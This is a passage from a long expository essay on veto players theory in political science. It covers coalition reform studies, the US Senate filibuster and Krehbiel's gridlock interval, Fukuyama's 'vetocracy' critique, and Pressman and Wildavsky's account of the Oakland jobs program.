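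Governments also introduced about 26 percent more reform measures in years when the economy shrank. The predicted number was about 18 a year for a government that closely resembled those of the previous four years, and about 25 for the one that differed most. Angelova and colleagues warn against concluding that these explanations are better than veto players theory. A recession gives a coalition a reason to act, and distance between the partners makes it harder to agree on what to do, so both can affect reform in the same year.

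Looking for an effect in a subgroup after finding none overall is risky, because some subgroup will often show a pattern by chance. But the choice of this subgroup follows from the definition of a veto player, and Tsebelis had found the same pattern with different laws and a different measure of party positions. The two studies cover some of the same countries and years, so they are not fully independent, but their agreement makes chance a less likely explanation.

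The size of the effect is harder to judge. A count of measures gives a small benefit change the same weight as a new pension system. If divided coalitions pass many small measures because they cannot agree on large ones, the count understates how much their divisions hold them back. Vetoes also don't explain most of why more measures pass in some years than in others. When Angelova and colleagues let the effect of distance depend on the type of cabinet, the fit of their model rose only from 0.302 to 0.313 on a scale from 0 to 1.

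### Tests in other countries and policy areas

In *Constraining Ministerial Power*, Becher (2009) examined whether ministers get the reforms their parties want. He studied unemployment insurance and employment protection in 20 industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000. A minister's party affected reforms only when the veto players' policy positions were fairly close, and the effect shrank as those positions moved apart. This supports the theory without relying on a count of laws.

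Kathleen Bawn's study of West German budgets, which Tsebelis cites in support, follows one party through two coalitions. When the Social Democrats joined a government with the Christian Democrats in 1966, spending on programmes they favoured rose significantly. In 1969 the Social Democrats became the larger party in a new coalition with the Free Democrats. Spending on those programmes should then have risen further if governments simply followed their largest party, but it did not. Bawn attributes this to the Free Democrats, who wanted to hold spending down and had a veto.

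Other results are weaker. Angelova and colleagues report that Conley and Bekafigo found only a marginal effect of distance on significant bills in Ireland between 1949 and 2000. Boockmann found no support for the theory in 17 democracies' decisions on ratifying 52 international labour conventions. But a government can ratify a convention that its laws already satisfy, so ratification may not always involve a change that anyone would want to block. Amie Kreppel found that Italian governments with more parties passed fewer laws, but she did not separate major laws from minor ones or measure how far apart the parties were. Joel Hellman found the opposite in countries moving from communism to market economies, where governments with more parties made more substantial reforms.

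In *The Political Economy of Germany's 'Agenda 2010' Reforms*, Freier argues that veto player theory can explain Agenda 2010, a large overhaul of Germany's labour market and welfare system, even though Germany has many veto players. According to Freier, unions and employers, the federal states, and divisions within the national government blocked reform at different times between 1983 and 2002, and reform became possible in 2003 because all three obstacles had weakened. This is plausible, but it supports the theory only if there is evidence, other than the reform's passage, that the obstacles had weakened.

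### Who can really refuse

Tsebelis counts every governing party as a veto player, even in an oversized coalition, because a party can resign if its partners ignore it, and like-minded parties may follow. The other parties presumably had some reason to include a partner whose votes they did not need, and that reason still applies when they disagree with it.

The political scientist Kaare Strøm doubts that such a party would often carry out the threat. A small party that resigned would lose its ministries and influence, while the government would keep its majority. Tsebelis concedes part of this point in his 2000 article, where he accepts that a party may sometimes dislike a policy without wanting to cause a crisis, and that it is then not a veto player. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a researcher would have to know in advance which disagreements a party would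 resign over.

Tsebelis also argues that minority governments can usually act as if they had a majority. They tend to sit in the political centre, so they can pass one bill with votes from the left and another with votes from the right. They also have procedural advantages in parliament, including control over which proposals come to a vote.

Ganghof replies that this argument assumes opposition parties care only about policy. Suppose a minority party runs the city with the bus subsidy and wants to raise the subsidy from 40 percent to 50. It needs the votes of an opposition party that would like 70. If the opposition cares only about fares, it will accept 50 because it prefers that to 40. The governing party then gets exactly what it wants, and the opposition's power to refuse doesn't change the outcome.

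But the opposition also wants to win the next election, and voters may give the governing party the credit for any improvement. Ganghof represents this with a "sacrifice ratio". This is the greatest distance from its ideal that a party will accept, divided by the distance between its ideal and the status quo. Tsebelis assumes a ratio of 1, so a party accepts any improvement. The opposition's ideal is 30 points from the status quo. With a ratio of 0.6, it will accept nothing more than 18 points from its ideal, so the governing party must offer at least 52. With a ratio of 0.3, it will accept nothing below 61, which is above the governing party's limit of 60. The subsidy then stays at 40 even though both parties want to raise it.

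A junior partner in a coalition may have a ratio above 1, because it shares the credit and wants to stay in office. It might even accept a figure slightly worse for it than the status quo. A party in government could therefore be a weaker veto player than one outside government.

If so, a count of the parties in government wrongly includes partners whom the others can outvote and leaves out opposition parties whose votes a minority government needs. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Curini and Zucchini, whose model fit considerably better when they counted the opposition parties supporting minority governments as veto players.

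Constitutional vetoes raise the same difficulty. Jahn (2013), in *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics*, points out that counting the places where someone could block a law does not show when anyone actually does. Ganghof and Eppner (2016), in *Equilibrium Veto Players*, likewise argue that institutions with equal formal powers constrain governments to different degrees. The Australian Senate can reject any bill, but for most of the time between 1962 and 2003 small parties and independents held the deciding seats. They had almost no chance of governing, so they gained little from making the government fail, and they were wary of looking obstructive. The main opposition party would have had more reason to reject bills if it had controlled the Senate.

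### What the parties want

Even when a researcher knows who the veto players are, it can be hard to tell what those players want. Ganghof distinguishes between the results a party hopes for, such as economic growth, and the laws it thinks will produce them. A party can change its mind about which laws will work without changing its goals.

In 1986 the United States cut its tax rates on companies and high incomes, and other countries came under pressure to follow. Hallerberg and Basinger found that governments with more than one veto player made smaller cuts, as the theory predicts. Labour governments in Australia and New Zealand made some of the largest cuts, although they did not generally favour lower taxes for the rich. Tsebelis explains that single-party governments could act quickly once they had decided to.

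Ganghof asks why governments decided to cut taxes. They probably did so because finance ministers of all parties had changed their minds about the effects of high tax rates. But if parties on the left and right came to agree across countries, they may also have come to agree within them, and extra veto players would then matter much less. Australia supports this argument. The Labor government was not the only veto player, since the Senate could have rejected the tax cuts, yet they passed.

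The distinction also complicates the idea of absorption. Tsebelis expects courts to add little constraint in most cases, because parties choose judges whose views are close to their own. In Germany, judges and politicians agreed that the state should tax different kinds of income equally. But politicians also had to think about budgets and elections, so they passed laws that taxed some kinds more lightly. The Constitutional Court did not, and it became an important veto player on tax even though it shared the parties' basic principle.

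Researchers usually have to infer what politicians want from what they do. Unless they have independent grounds for saying who the veto players are and what those players want, they can make the theory fit almost any outcome after the fact. Giuliano Bonoli studied pension reform in several European countries and found that the British government had made significant concessions, although it governed alone. He explained the concessions by treating parts of the executive as separate veto players. Ganghof suggests that ministers may instead have realised how much money their original plan would require or how many votes it would lose them.

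Ganghof doubted that Tsebelis's labour law study could have disproved the theory, because if it had found no effect, people would probably have blamed the rough measure of party positions. Fourteen years later, Angelova and colleagues did find no effect across all governments, and they responded by questioning which parties count as veto players. Ganghof might see this as another way of rescuing the theory. But new data could contradict the narrower claim that remains, which is that minimal winning cabinets should pass fewer reforms when their parties are further apart.

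### Compensating the losers

The political scientist Johannes Lindvall thinks the side deals that Tsebelis leaves out of the theory explain how countries that share power manage to reform. In *Reform Capacity*, he describes two ways to pass changes that benefit society as a whole. A country can concentrate power, so that the government can ignore the people who would lose from a reform, or share power and compensate them.

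Suppose that opening a market to imports would bring most citizens a total gain of 100 and cost the workers in one industry 30. A coalition party that represents those workers will veto the reform. If the government offers the workers retraining and pensions worth 40, they come out 10 ahead and everyone else still gains 60. A government that did not need the party's votes could have passed the reform without compensating the workers. In this example, the reform still passes, but the extra veto shifts its cost from the workers to everyone else.

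Bonoli's study fits this pattern. Pension reforms succeeded in every country he examined, but governments made more concessions where opponents had more points at which to block them, a difference that a count of successful reforms would have missed.

The argument is consistent with the rule that adding a veto player can never make a given proposal easier to pass. The government still has to satisfy one more party, but it does so by changing the proposal to include the payment. A veto can even be a useful test of a reform, because if the winners could not afford to compensate the losers, the reform may do more harm than good.

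Compensation has limits, which Lindvall set out in a report on Sweden for SNS, a Swedish research institute. SNS's *Six Obstacles for Political Reforms* (2021) gives the example of early retirement, which many European countries encouraged in the 1970s and 1980s in response to rising unemployment. This was so expensive that it led to calls for further reform in the 1990s and 2000s. Compensation may also need a costly bureaucracy, and it works badly on issues such as immigration, which people tend to see in all-or-nothing terms. And as with the towns and their water plant, a party that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate its losses.

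Andersson and Lindvall (2018) argue that governments with concentrated power typically do better in crises, when delay causes harm, and that governments with shared power do better at long-term investment. A promise to pay for something over twenty years is easier to believe if the next government cannot cancel it alone.

### Consensus democracy without more vetoes

The political scientist Arend Lijphart divided democracies into majoritarian ones, such as Britain, where one party usually governs alone, and consensus democracies, where parties win seats in proportion to their votes and usually share power. Anthony McGann and Michael Latner argue in *The Calculus of Consensus Democracy* (2013) that consensus democracies need not have more veto players than majoritarian ones. Many of them pass ordinary laws by a simple majority in parliament and have few other bodies that can block them. Parties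 have to cooperate because none has a majority, but no particular party has to be included.

In Tsebelis's parliament of five equal parties, each party belongs to six of the ten possible three-party majorities. If a party asks too much for its support, the others can form one of the four majorities that exclude it. A party that loses today has a fair chance of joining the next majority, which protects it even though it has no veto.

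Tsebelis agrees with McGann and Latner that shifting majorities make change easier, so they disagree only about fixed coalitions. Tsebelis treats each partner as a veto player for as long as the coalition lasts, and the results for minimal winning cabinets support this. McGann and Latner emphasise that the other parties can replace a partner, which limits how much it can block over a longer period. Parties can't replace a president or an upper house in the same way, so if one of those refuses a change, a majority in parliament may have to wait for the next election.

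## The United States Congress and Fukuyama's charge of vetocracy

American voters elect the president, the Senate and the House of Representatives separately and for fixed terms. If one of the three rejects a bill, the other two can't look for a more willing partner, as a party in a coalition government might.

The political scientist Francis Fukuyama calls the United States a "vetocracy", a system in which too many actors can block collective decisions. These vetoes make major laws hard to pass, especially when the two parties are far apart and neither dominates. It is less clear that they have caused a general decline in American government. Some of them have also restrained presidents whom Fukuyama considers dangerous.

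### The approvals a federal bill needs

The House and Senate must both pass a federal bill in identical wording. A majority in the House is 218 of its 435 members. The president can then sign or veto the bill. Two thirds of each chamber can override a veto, but Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten vetoes.

The Senate passes bills by simple majority, but its rules let senators prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 vote to end it. This tactic, the filibuster, allows 41 senators to stop most bills. Judges and other presidential nominees are exempt, as are certain budget bills.

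Committees can also stop a bill by never voting on it. But a majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, so a House committee is an approval point and not a veto player.

Tsebelis treats the Senate as a body that needs a supermajority to pass bills, whatever its formal rule. When there are several issues to settle, a simple majority can nearly always find some replacement for the status quo. But as the required share of votes rises, the winset (the set of alternatives that can defeat the status quo) shrinks and may become empty.

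Supporters need 60 votes however many senators are present, so an absent senator helps the opponents. If 10 senators are away, supporters need two thirds of those present, and if 20 are away, they need three quarters. Tsebelis describes the same problem in the European Parliament, where some amendments need the votes of half of all members. Its leaders responded by holding most votes on Wednesdays, when more members were there.

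Members who oppose everything have a similar effect. In late 2009 the Democrats and their allies held exactly 60 Senate seats, and no Republican would vote for President Obama's health insurance reform, the Affordable Care Act, so each of the 60 had a veto. Joseph Lieberman used his to remove a proposed government-run insurance plan. Ben Nelson used his to obtain extra federal money for Nebraska, though Congress later took that money out. The bill passed the Senate 60 to 39.

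### The gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel put the filibuster and the presidential veto on a single scale. Suppose the senators are numbered from 1, the furthest left, to 100, the furthest right, and each senator's number is also their ideal policy. In this example, the president is at 10 and will veto any move to the right.

A move to the left needs 60 votes. The easiest 60 to win are senators 1 to 60, so senator 60 decides whether it passes. A move to the right needs 67 votes, enough to override the president. The easiest 67 to win are senators 34 to 100, so senator 34 decides. If the present policy is anywhere between senators 34 and 60, senator 60 will block any move to the left and senator 34 will block any move to the right. Krehbiel calls this range the gridlock interval. It is the core of the system, assuming for simplicity that the House has the same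 spread of opinion as the Senate.

A policy outside the interval can change, though perhaps only slightly. If the policy is now at 30, senator 34 will accept nothing beyond 38, even though most senators would prefer one much further to the right.

Replacing the president with one at 90 shifts the interval to 41–67. Policies between 34 and 41 can now change, while those between 60 and 67 no longer can. But the interval is still 26 points wide, and it would be just as wide whichever party controlled the Senate. Krehbiel therefore expected gridlock to be common even when one party holds the presidency and both chambers.

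### Whether divided government reduces the number of laws

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew listed 267 major laws passed between 1947 and 1990, using journalists' end-of-session reviews and policy specialists' later judgements. Congress passed an average of 12.8 major laws per two-year term when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers, and 11.7 when control was divided.

The small difference seems to count against veto players theory, since a president and a Congress from different parties should block each other more often. Tsebelis replies that the filibuster makes the consent of both parties necessary even when one party holds both the presidency and Congress. From 1979 until he wrote in 2000, the minority party always had enough senators to block a bill. A president of either party was unlikely to veto a bill that had won some of them over, and Congress might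 well have had the votes to override a veto. Tsebelis cites David Jones, who made the same argument and found that the partisan make-up of a bill's support in the House predicted well whether it survived.

This reply works better for the end of Mayhew's period than for the beginning. The 60-vote rule dates from 1975. Before that, ending a debate took two thirds of the senators voting, but senators seldom filibustered anything except civil rights bills, and most major laws of the 1950s faced no filibuster. A better explanation for those years is that the parties overlapped, so presidents could often find votes in the other party.

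A unified government can also fail to pass its legislation when there is no filibuster. In 1993 and 1994 the Democrats held the presidency and both chambers, but President Clinton's health insurance plan still collapsed. Tsebelis notes that congressional committees proposed so many contradictory changes that Congress abandoned the plan before the Senate's rules could affect the outcome.

Sarah Binder objected to Mayhew's evidence for a different reason. He had counted the laws Congress passed but not the problems it faced. Twelve major laws are a better record when the country has 20 pressing issues than when it has 40. In a 1999 article and the book *Stalemate* (2003), Binder identified issues from *New York Times* editorials and calculated the share Congress had left unresolved. By that measure, divided government did make gridlock worse, as did a shortage of moderates and disagreement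 between the House and the Senate. Krehbiel's simplified model leaves out disagreement between the chambers. In 2014 Binder reported that Congress was at times failing to act on three quarters of the most prominent issues.

One newspaper's editorials are an imperfect record of what the country needed. A liberal paper might ask for more new laws under a conservative president, which would make divided government look worse whenever that president faced a Democratic Congress. Still, Binder's result is closer than Mayhew's to what veto players theory predicts, because the theory is about the share of wanted changes that get through. Both results can be right if divided governments pass about as many laws as unified ones but leave more undone.

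### How polarisation turns checks into a vetocracy

Fukuyama made the charge of vetocracy in a 2013 essay for The American Interest and developed it a year later in the book *Political Order and Political Decay*. He uses "vetocracy" to mean that the system of checks and balances makes it extremely difficult for an electoral majority to get a collective decision.

Fukuyama attributes the recent deterioration to the parties moving apart while remaining about equally popular. The president's veto and the two chambers are more than two centuries old, so they can't explain it by themselves. In the mid-twentieth century, many southern Democrats were more conservative than many northern Republicans, and a bill could pass with votes from both parties. Once nearly all Democrats stood to the left of nearly all Republicans, bipartisan majorities became rare, and the old vetoes blocked much more legislation.

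Both of Fukuyama's conditions matter in Krehbiel's model. The table gives the gridlock interval for three invented Senates under a president at 10. In the polarised Senates, the position of each senator in the left-wing party is half the senator's number (senator 34 is at 17), and in the right-wing party it is 50 plus half the senator's number (senator 80 is at 90).

| Senate | Interval if bills need 60 votes | Interval if bills need 51 votes |
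|---|---|---|
| Senators evenly spread | 34 to 60 | 34 to 51 |
| Distant parties, left has 52 seats and right has 48 | 17 to 80 | 17 to 25.5 |
| Distant parties, left has 62 seats and right has 38 | 17 to 30 | 17 to 25.5 |

When the seats are split 52 to 48, policies on almost two thirds of the scale cannot be changed. With 62 seats, the left-wing party needs no votes from the other party, and the part of the scale where policies cannot be changed shrinks to 13 points, even though the parties are as far apart as before.

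The right-hand column shows the effect of abolishing the filibuster. The party with 52 seats could then pass almost anything it liked, and so could its opponents after winning the presidency and 52 seats. A policy at 20 might jump to 75 and then back a few years later, which Americans who complain about gridlock might not prefer.

Fukuyama's example of an extreme veto is the government shutdown of October 2013. The Tea Party, a conservative movement within the Republican party, had nothing like a majority in Congress, yet it was able to threaten the operation of the whole government because the budget could not pass without its allies' consent. (It depended on Republican leaders who were unwilling to pass a budget with Democratic votes, which they eventually did.)

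### The British and American budgets

Fukuyama compares this with Britain, where the party in government normally controls the House of Commons. Treasury officials draw up the budget on instructions from the prime minister and the cabinet. The chancellor, who is the finance minister, then presents it to the Commons, which usually accepts or rejects it in a single vote within a week or two.

An American president also proposes a budget, but Congress is free to ignore it. Several committees work on the spending bills for months. Party leaders can't force their members to vote for the bills, so they make deals with them one at a time. Fukuyama argues that each of these negotiations gives lobbyists another chance to insert a favour for their clients. Lobbyists in Britain have much less reason to approach an ordinary member of parliament, who has little influence over the party's position.

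The British procedure is faster, and a budget written in one place is more likely to fit together, but it may not produce better budgets. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without saying how it would pay for them. The pound fell, the government's borrowing costs jumped, and within four weeks a new chancellor had cancelled most of the cuts and Truss had announced her resignation. Congress would probably have taken months over such a plan and might have refused it, but it would also have taken much longer to correct the mistake.

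Nor has Britain avoided the deficits that Fukuyama blames on American vetoes. It has borrowed money in most years since the 1970s.

### Courts, lobbyists and the judgement of decay

Fukuyama's list of vetoes is longer than Tsebelis's. Tsebelis counts a court that can strike down a law as a veto player, at least when its views differ from those of the other players. Fukuyama is more concerned with lawsuits over how agencies carry out laws that Congress has already passed.

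In the 1960s and 1970s Congress passed more than two dozen major civil rights and environmental laws. Congress was reluctant to give federal agencies strong enforcement powers, so it made suing easier for private citizens. Private enforcement cases rose from fewer than 100 a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. A group that loses a vote in Congress can now continue the fight in court.

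In the 1970s, the Port of Oakland in California decided to deepen its harbour for larger container ships. Several federal and state agencies had to approve the plan, and opponents went to court over one proposal after another for disposing of the toxic mud from the dredging. By the time the port had a final plan in 1994, the cost had risen to many times the first estimate. Permit rules and lawsuits also delay housing and power lines. Fukuyama complained to GZERO Media in 2025 of "way too many rules" for building anything.

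Lobbying grew over the same period. Washington had 175 registered lobbying firms in 1971 and 2,500 ten years later. Fukuyama thinks the banks' lobbyists helped shape the law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. A law limiting the size of banks would have needed only a few pages, but Congress never considered one. It instead passed a law hundreds of pages long that required regulators to write many more pages of rules.

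A lobby is not a veto player in Tsebelis's sense, because Congress can pass a law without its consent. If a bank persuades a senator whose vote is needed to pass a bill, the senator has the veto, and including the bank would count the same refusal twice. Fukuyama dismisses studies that find lobbying has little measurable effect, arguing that interest groups would not waste so much money. But two rival industries might each have to spend heavily to cancel out the other's lobbying.

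Courts sometimes bring about changes that other veto players have blocked. In 1954 the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in public schools, when the southern states were determined to keep it and Congress had not acted. Fukuyama discusses this case at length and accepts that courts have expanded what the government does. He complains about both an inability to decide and many badly coordinated obligations, but the word "vetocracy" fits only the inability to decide.

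Tsebelis treats policy stability as good or bad depending on what one thinks of the status quo, but Fukuyama calls the American version decay. He argues that Americans distrust their government, so Congress constrains officials with detailed rules. The rules make agencies slow and expensive, which confirms the distrust and leads to more rules.

This could well happen, and the harbour illustrates it well. But the essay supports the argument with examples chosen to fit, and public trust has also fallen for other reasons, including the Vietnam War and the Watergate scandal. Fukuyama has since described other causes of America's difficulty in building things. He told Mounk, in *The Eras of Francis Fukuyama* (2026), that the loss of manufacturing skills and a change in ambitions had contributed, along with excessive permitting. He said that young progressives in the 1930s wanted to run a federal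 agency, whereas their successors join law firms that sue the government to stop it from doing things.

### How an unchanged law can have new effects

Veto players can keep the text of a law the same while the world around it changes. The political scientist Jacob Hacker called the result "policy drift" in a 2004 article on American social policy.

The federal minimum wage rose to $7.25 an hour in July 2009 and was still at that level in the summer of 2025. Prices rose by about half over that period, so the wage bought about a third less. Congress did not have to vote for this cut, because opponents of a higher minimum wage only had to block an increase.

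In the 1980s and 1990s, conservatives tried to shrink the American welfare state but repealed very little of it, so many scholars concluded that it had survived intact. Hacker pointed out that employers were meanwhile cutting back on health insurance and guaranteed pensions, which many Americans relied on in place of public programmes. Congress did not extend the public programmes to fill the gap. Families ended up carrying more of the risk of illness and poverty in old age, and a study that looked only for repealed laws would have missed that change.

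In Krehbiel's Senate of evenly spread senators, with the president at 10, suppose that inflation slowly moves the real effect of a law rightward from 40. Until it reaches 60, senator 60 will block any attempt to move it back. If it reaches 64, the same senator will accept a correction only as far back as 56, so Congress recovers 8 of the 24 points of drift.

Drift does not always favour conservatives. During the inflation of the 1970s, rising wages pushed Americans into higher tax brackets although their real incomes had hardly changed, and the government collected more tax without passing a tax increase. A 1981 law ended this by linking the brackets to prices, as Congress had done for old-age pensions in 1972. Such a link lets a policy keep its effect without further consent, but every veto player must first agree to it, and those who gain from the drift have a reason to refuse.

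### Refusing a change that everyone wants

A player may also refuse a proposal it likes, because the proposal will become the next status quo. Wioletta Dziuda and Antoine Loeper worked this out mathematically in a 2016 article, *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo*. In their model, two players must agree on any change, their preferences shift with circumstances, and each agreement stays in force until they agree on something else.

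Suppose two parties both want the government to spend more during a recession. For the thriftier party, the extra spending is worth 4 this year. When the economy recovers, it will want to stop, but the other party will veto any cut. If the spending then leaves the thriftier party worse off by 3 a year for two years, agreeing to it now means gaining 4 and losing 6. So it refuses, and the country goes without spending that both parties think it needs.

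The thriftier party refuses the spending because the other party could later veto ending it. If the thriftier party could end the spending on its own, it would have no reason to refuse. Dziuda and Loeper find that players in this position act as if they disagreed more than they do, and that in some cases they never change anything, even at times when both would gain. Someone who counted vetoes and assumed that players consider only the present would therefore underestimate how much vetoes prevent.

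An expiry date can solve the problem. If the extra spending stops automatically after a year, the thriftier party gains 4 and can end the programme by doing nothing. Congress often passes temporary measures, perhaps partly for this reason. It is hard to measure how often legislators refuse something they currently want, because a party that fears being stuck with a policy will usually say it dislikes it.

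### What the vetoes protect

As the parties move apart, vetoes block more changes, but the case for them also becomes stronger because each party has more to fear from a government run by the other. *The American Interest*, which published Fukuyama's essay, later wrote that checks had turned back "some of President Trump's worst instincts" but that vetocracy would cause other problems in the long run.

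Vetoes can also make a government's promises more believable, which economists call credible commitment. For example, a power station might cost a company 100 to build and earn it 150 at the prices the government is offering. The company can't move the station once it is built, so if the government then halved the price, the company would earn only 75. If the company puts the chance of this at 80 percent, it expects to earn 90 and does not build. If an independent second chamber that could block the price cut lowers the chance to 20 percent, the company expects to earn 135 and builds. The government gets its power station because it is less free to change the price later.

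In a 2002 article covering two centuries, Witold Henisz found that countries where policy was harder to change invested more in infrastructure. His finding is compatible with Fukuyama's argument that vetoes are to blame for America's failure to build, because the two concern different decisions. Investors want the rules on prices and ownership to last, but they don't want a dozen agencies and any number of litigants to rule on each project. A country could offer both stable laws and quick permits.

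Philip Keefer and David Stasavage (2003) found a similar benefit in monetary policy. Many governments have passed laws that make the central bank independent, so politicians can't order it to cut interest rates before an election. Keefer and Stasavage found that these laws reduced inflation only in countries with several veto players. A government that faces no veto can rewrite the law as soon as it becomes inconvenient, and businesses and unions know this when they set prices and wages.

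A promise can be hard to reverse and still be unwise. The exemptions that companies have won in the American tax code, for example, are hard to remove, so the companies that benefit can plan around them with confidence.

### Acting without Congress since 2025

All the vetoes described so far apply to passing a law. A president who acts by executive order avoids them, and Congress faces them instead if it tries to overturn the order by law. William Howell analysed this advantage in *Power without Persuasion* (2003), using a model like Krehbiel's.

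With the evenly spread Senate and a president at 90, the gridlock interval runs from 41 to 67. If a policy is at 50, Congress will not pass a bill to move it to 66. But if the president moves it to 66 by executive order and the courts allow it, Congress can't move it back, because senator 67 would vote to uphold the president's veto.

This describes much of Donald Trump's second term. In The UnPopulist's *What Will Come of Trump's Radical Remaking of the Presidency?* (2026), Fukuyama accuses the president of taking over powers that belong to Congress. His examples include refusing to spend money Congress had voted, closing an agency Congress had created and starting a major war without asking it. In *Under Trump, You ‘Petition The King’*, Fukuyama told Gardels that people who want a change under Trump no longer go to Congress but "petition the king". According to Johnson's *Social Trust Has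 Really Eroded* (2025), Fukuyama sees the same pattern in Hungary and India, where an elected leader treats victory as permission to remove the constraints on the office.

The courts have stopped some of this. The Supreme Court overturned Trump's order ending birthright citizenship and the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency law. But in *Trump v. Slaughter* it let the president dismiss members of most independent agencies, with an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Despite his criticism of vetocracy, Fukuyama defends a veto here and thinks protection from dismissal should have been the rule. He argues in The UnPopulist that the executive branch has become so large that it needs internal checks, and that protecting officials from dismissal helps to preserve their expertise.

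Congress did much less, although it had lost none of its formal powers. Brookings' *Is the growth of executive power a threat to constitutional democracy?* (2025) observes that checks work only if the members of each branch want to defend its powers. Tsebelis's idea of absorption leads to the same conclusion. He wrote in 2000 that if American parties were completely united, a party that held the House, the Senate and the presidency would be a single veto player. They were not united then, but the closer they come to unity, the less a Congress led by the president's party will restrain the president, and the more will depend on the courts.

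Fukuyama thinks the vetoes helped to bring about the attack on them, so he does not regard his two worries as contradictory. He told Gardels that liberal societies accumulate procedures until they can hardly build a railway or convict a criminal, and that frustrated voters then turn to leaders who promise to ignore the rules. *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy* (Bauer, 2026) reports the same argument from an October interview. Jacobin's *Francis Fukuyama* (2026), a September interview, adds that left and right share the blame because both spent decades encouraging suspicion of the state.

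The evidence for this link is mixed. Thomas Carothers and Brendan Hartnett studied twelve countries in which democracy had weakened and found that poor economic results explained little. India and Poland, for example, had been doing well. In *Delivering for Democracy*, Fukuyama, Dann and Magaloni (2025) reply that a study of failing democracies alone can't settle the matter, because it has no healthy ones to compare them with. They are right about the method, but their objection leaves the question open. Someone would still have to show that gridlock in particular, rather than inflation or immigration, leads voters to support authoritarian candidates.

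In November 2026 the Democrats won control of both chambers. Fukuyama was delighted, and told Dalmia (2026), in *End of History Doesn’t Mean Civil Rights Gains Can’t Be Lost*, that they might end up with as many as 56 senators. With 56, they could reject the president's nominees and refuse bills, but they would be 4 votes short of ending a filibuster and 11 short of overriding a veto. The new Congress will therefore find it much easier to stop Trump's next law than to undo his past orders.

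A week later, in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative* (Dalmia, 2026), Fukuyama agreed with a summary of his views in which vetocracy was still one of the two big threats to the United States. The other was rulers' tendency to treat the state as a possession to share with family and friends. According to the summary, the country did well when it balanced a limited state with a strong one.

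Fukuyama expects the next president to be tempted to keep the powers that Trump has claimed, because the government was "over-constrained" before. He had already warned in 2013 that giving presidents more power to escape gridlock often creates as many problems as it solves. He recommends freeing officials from detailed rules about matters such as how to buy a computer, and letting them use their judgement within limits that Congress has set. That would remove many small vetoes over the work of government while leaving Congress and the courts able to block the president.

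## Seventy approvals for a jobs program in Oakland

A public works program can stall even after Congress has funded it. In 1966 a federal agency promised Oakland, California, about $23 million, from money Congress had already approved, for public works that were supposed to bring 3,000 jobs. Nearly everyone who had to approve the program liked the idea. Five years later it had created fewer than 100 jobs, by the best-known account, and builders had not started on the main project, an aircraft hangar.

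Pressman and Wildavsky (1984), in *Implementation*, first published in 1973, blamed the number of separate agreements the program needed, which they put at 70. Their arithmetic makes failure look almost certain, though later critics showed that it exaggerates the risk. But collecting 70 agreements can take years even if everyone says yes, and the critics said less about this delay.

### The promise and the people who had to agree

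Congress created the Economic Development Administration (EDA) in 1965 to bring work to places with persistent unemployment. That August, riots broke out in Watts, a mostly black district of Los Angeles, and officials feared Oakland would be next. Wicker (1973), a retired estate agent who lived in Oakland, adds in a review also called *Implementation* that the city had capable officials with detailed plans ready. The agency committed the money within months.

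Most of it was for two projects of roughly $10 million each, a marine terminal and the hangar. The Port of Oakland, the public body that runs the city's harbour and airport, would build the hangar and lease it to World Airways, a private airline. In return the airline would hire local people who had been out of work for a long time. Few of them had the skills to maintain aircraft, so the plan also needed a training scheme.

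The training scheme needed approval from the airline, the EDA, the state employment department, and units of the federal Departments of Labor and of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). They reviewed and negotiated for nearly two years. In 1968 HEW refused, and the training never took place.

The hangar stalled over money. World Airways rejected a contract that let the EDA reclaim funds if the airline hired too few people, and agreed only to supply a hiring plan. In 1968 the Port estimated that the hangar would cost nearly $5 million more than expected and asked the EDA to cover the increase. The EDA used the request to press the airline for firmer promises on hiring, then turned the Port down in early 1969. World Airways withdrew its plan and offered another with fewer jobs for minorities.

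Pressman and Wildavsky found few outright opponents of the program. They found people who shared its goal but had other priorities or disagreed about how to achieve it. Many EDA employees thought the agency should concentrate on small towns and rural areas. The Department of Health, Education and Welfare already supported a training centre nearby, which would have competed with the new scheme for funds. The Port and the EDA disagreed about the quality of the landfill under the terminal. Oakland's black leaders wanted the jobs but had little power to make others act faster.

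The book describes the causes of failure as "of a prosaic and everyday character", a phrase O'Toole (2011) quotes in *The EDA in Oakland*. He points out that the money was available, local actors seemed favourable and there seemed to be little conflict.

The dispute over the hiring contract fits this description less well because it was an ordinary conflict of interest. The EDA and World Airways both wanted a hangar, but each wanted the other to bear the loss if the jobs did not appear. The EDA also had a good reason to insist on the contract, since otherwise the airline could have received a hangar at public expense with no obligation to hire the unemployed.

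### How badly the program failed

The mayor of Oakland, John Reading, rejected the book's verdict. In December 1973 he wrote that, according to the Port, the marine terminal and an industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 percent of them for minorities. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, reports this letter and finds the dispute hard to settle. The regular employment figures covered five counties, so they could not show what had happened in Oakland alone. Unemployment across the five counties rose from 5.0 percent in 1965 to 5.7 percent in 1972.

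The two sides also counted jobs at different times. Large public works employ few permanent staff until they open, so the number of jobs could have grown from almost none in 1971 to many two years later. But the Port had an interest in reporting a high figure, and the letter does not show how many of the jobs went to people who had been unemployed or how many would have existed without the program.

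By the end of 1972 the EDA had spent more than $26 million on 53 projects in Oakland, according to Miernyk. Pressman and Wildavsky judged one of the smaller ones, a health centre in West Oakland, a success.

Pressman and Wildavsky also criticised the economic theory behind the program, which paid for buildings and equipment in the hope that employers would later hire the right people. They would have preferred to subsidise wages once a company had hired someone. Even with faster approvals, Oakland might have had its hangar by 1968 but still few jobs for the unemployed. A wage subsidy would also have needed fewer agreements, because a company that hired nobody would have received nothing, and the EDA would have had no money to reclaim.

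### Multiplying the chances

Pressman and Wildavsky listed 30 decision points in the program's history, stages at which it could not continue without a decision. Most needed the consent of more than one participant. Pressman and Wildavsky called each consent a clearance and counted 70 in all. There were far fewer than 70 participants, since the same ones had to agree repeatedly.

Suppose each clearance succeeds with the same probability *p*, a refusal is final, and no answer affects any other. The chance of getting all 70 is then *p*^70, by the same calculation as the chance that none of 150 Polish deputies would object.

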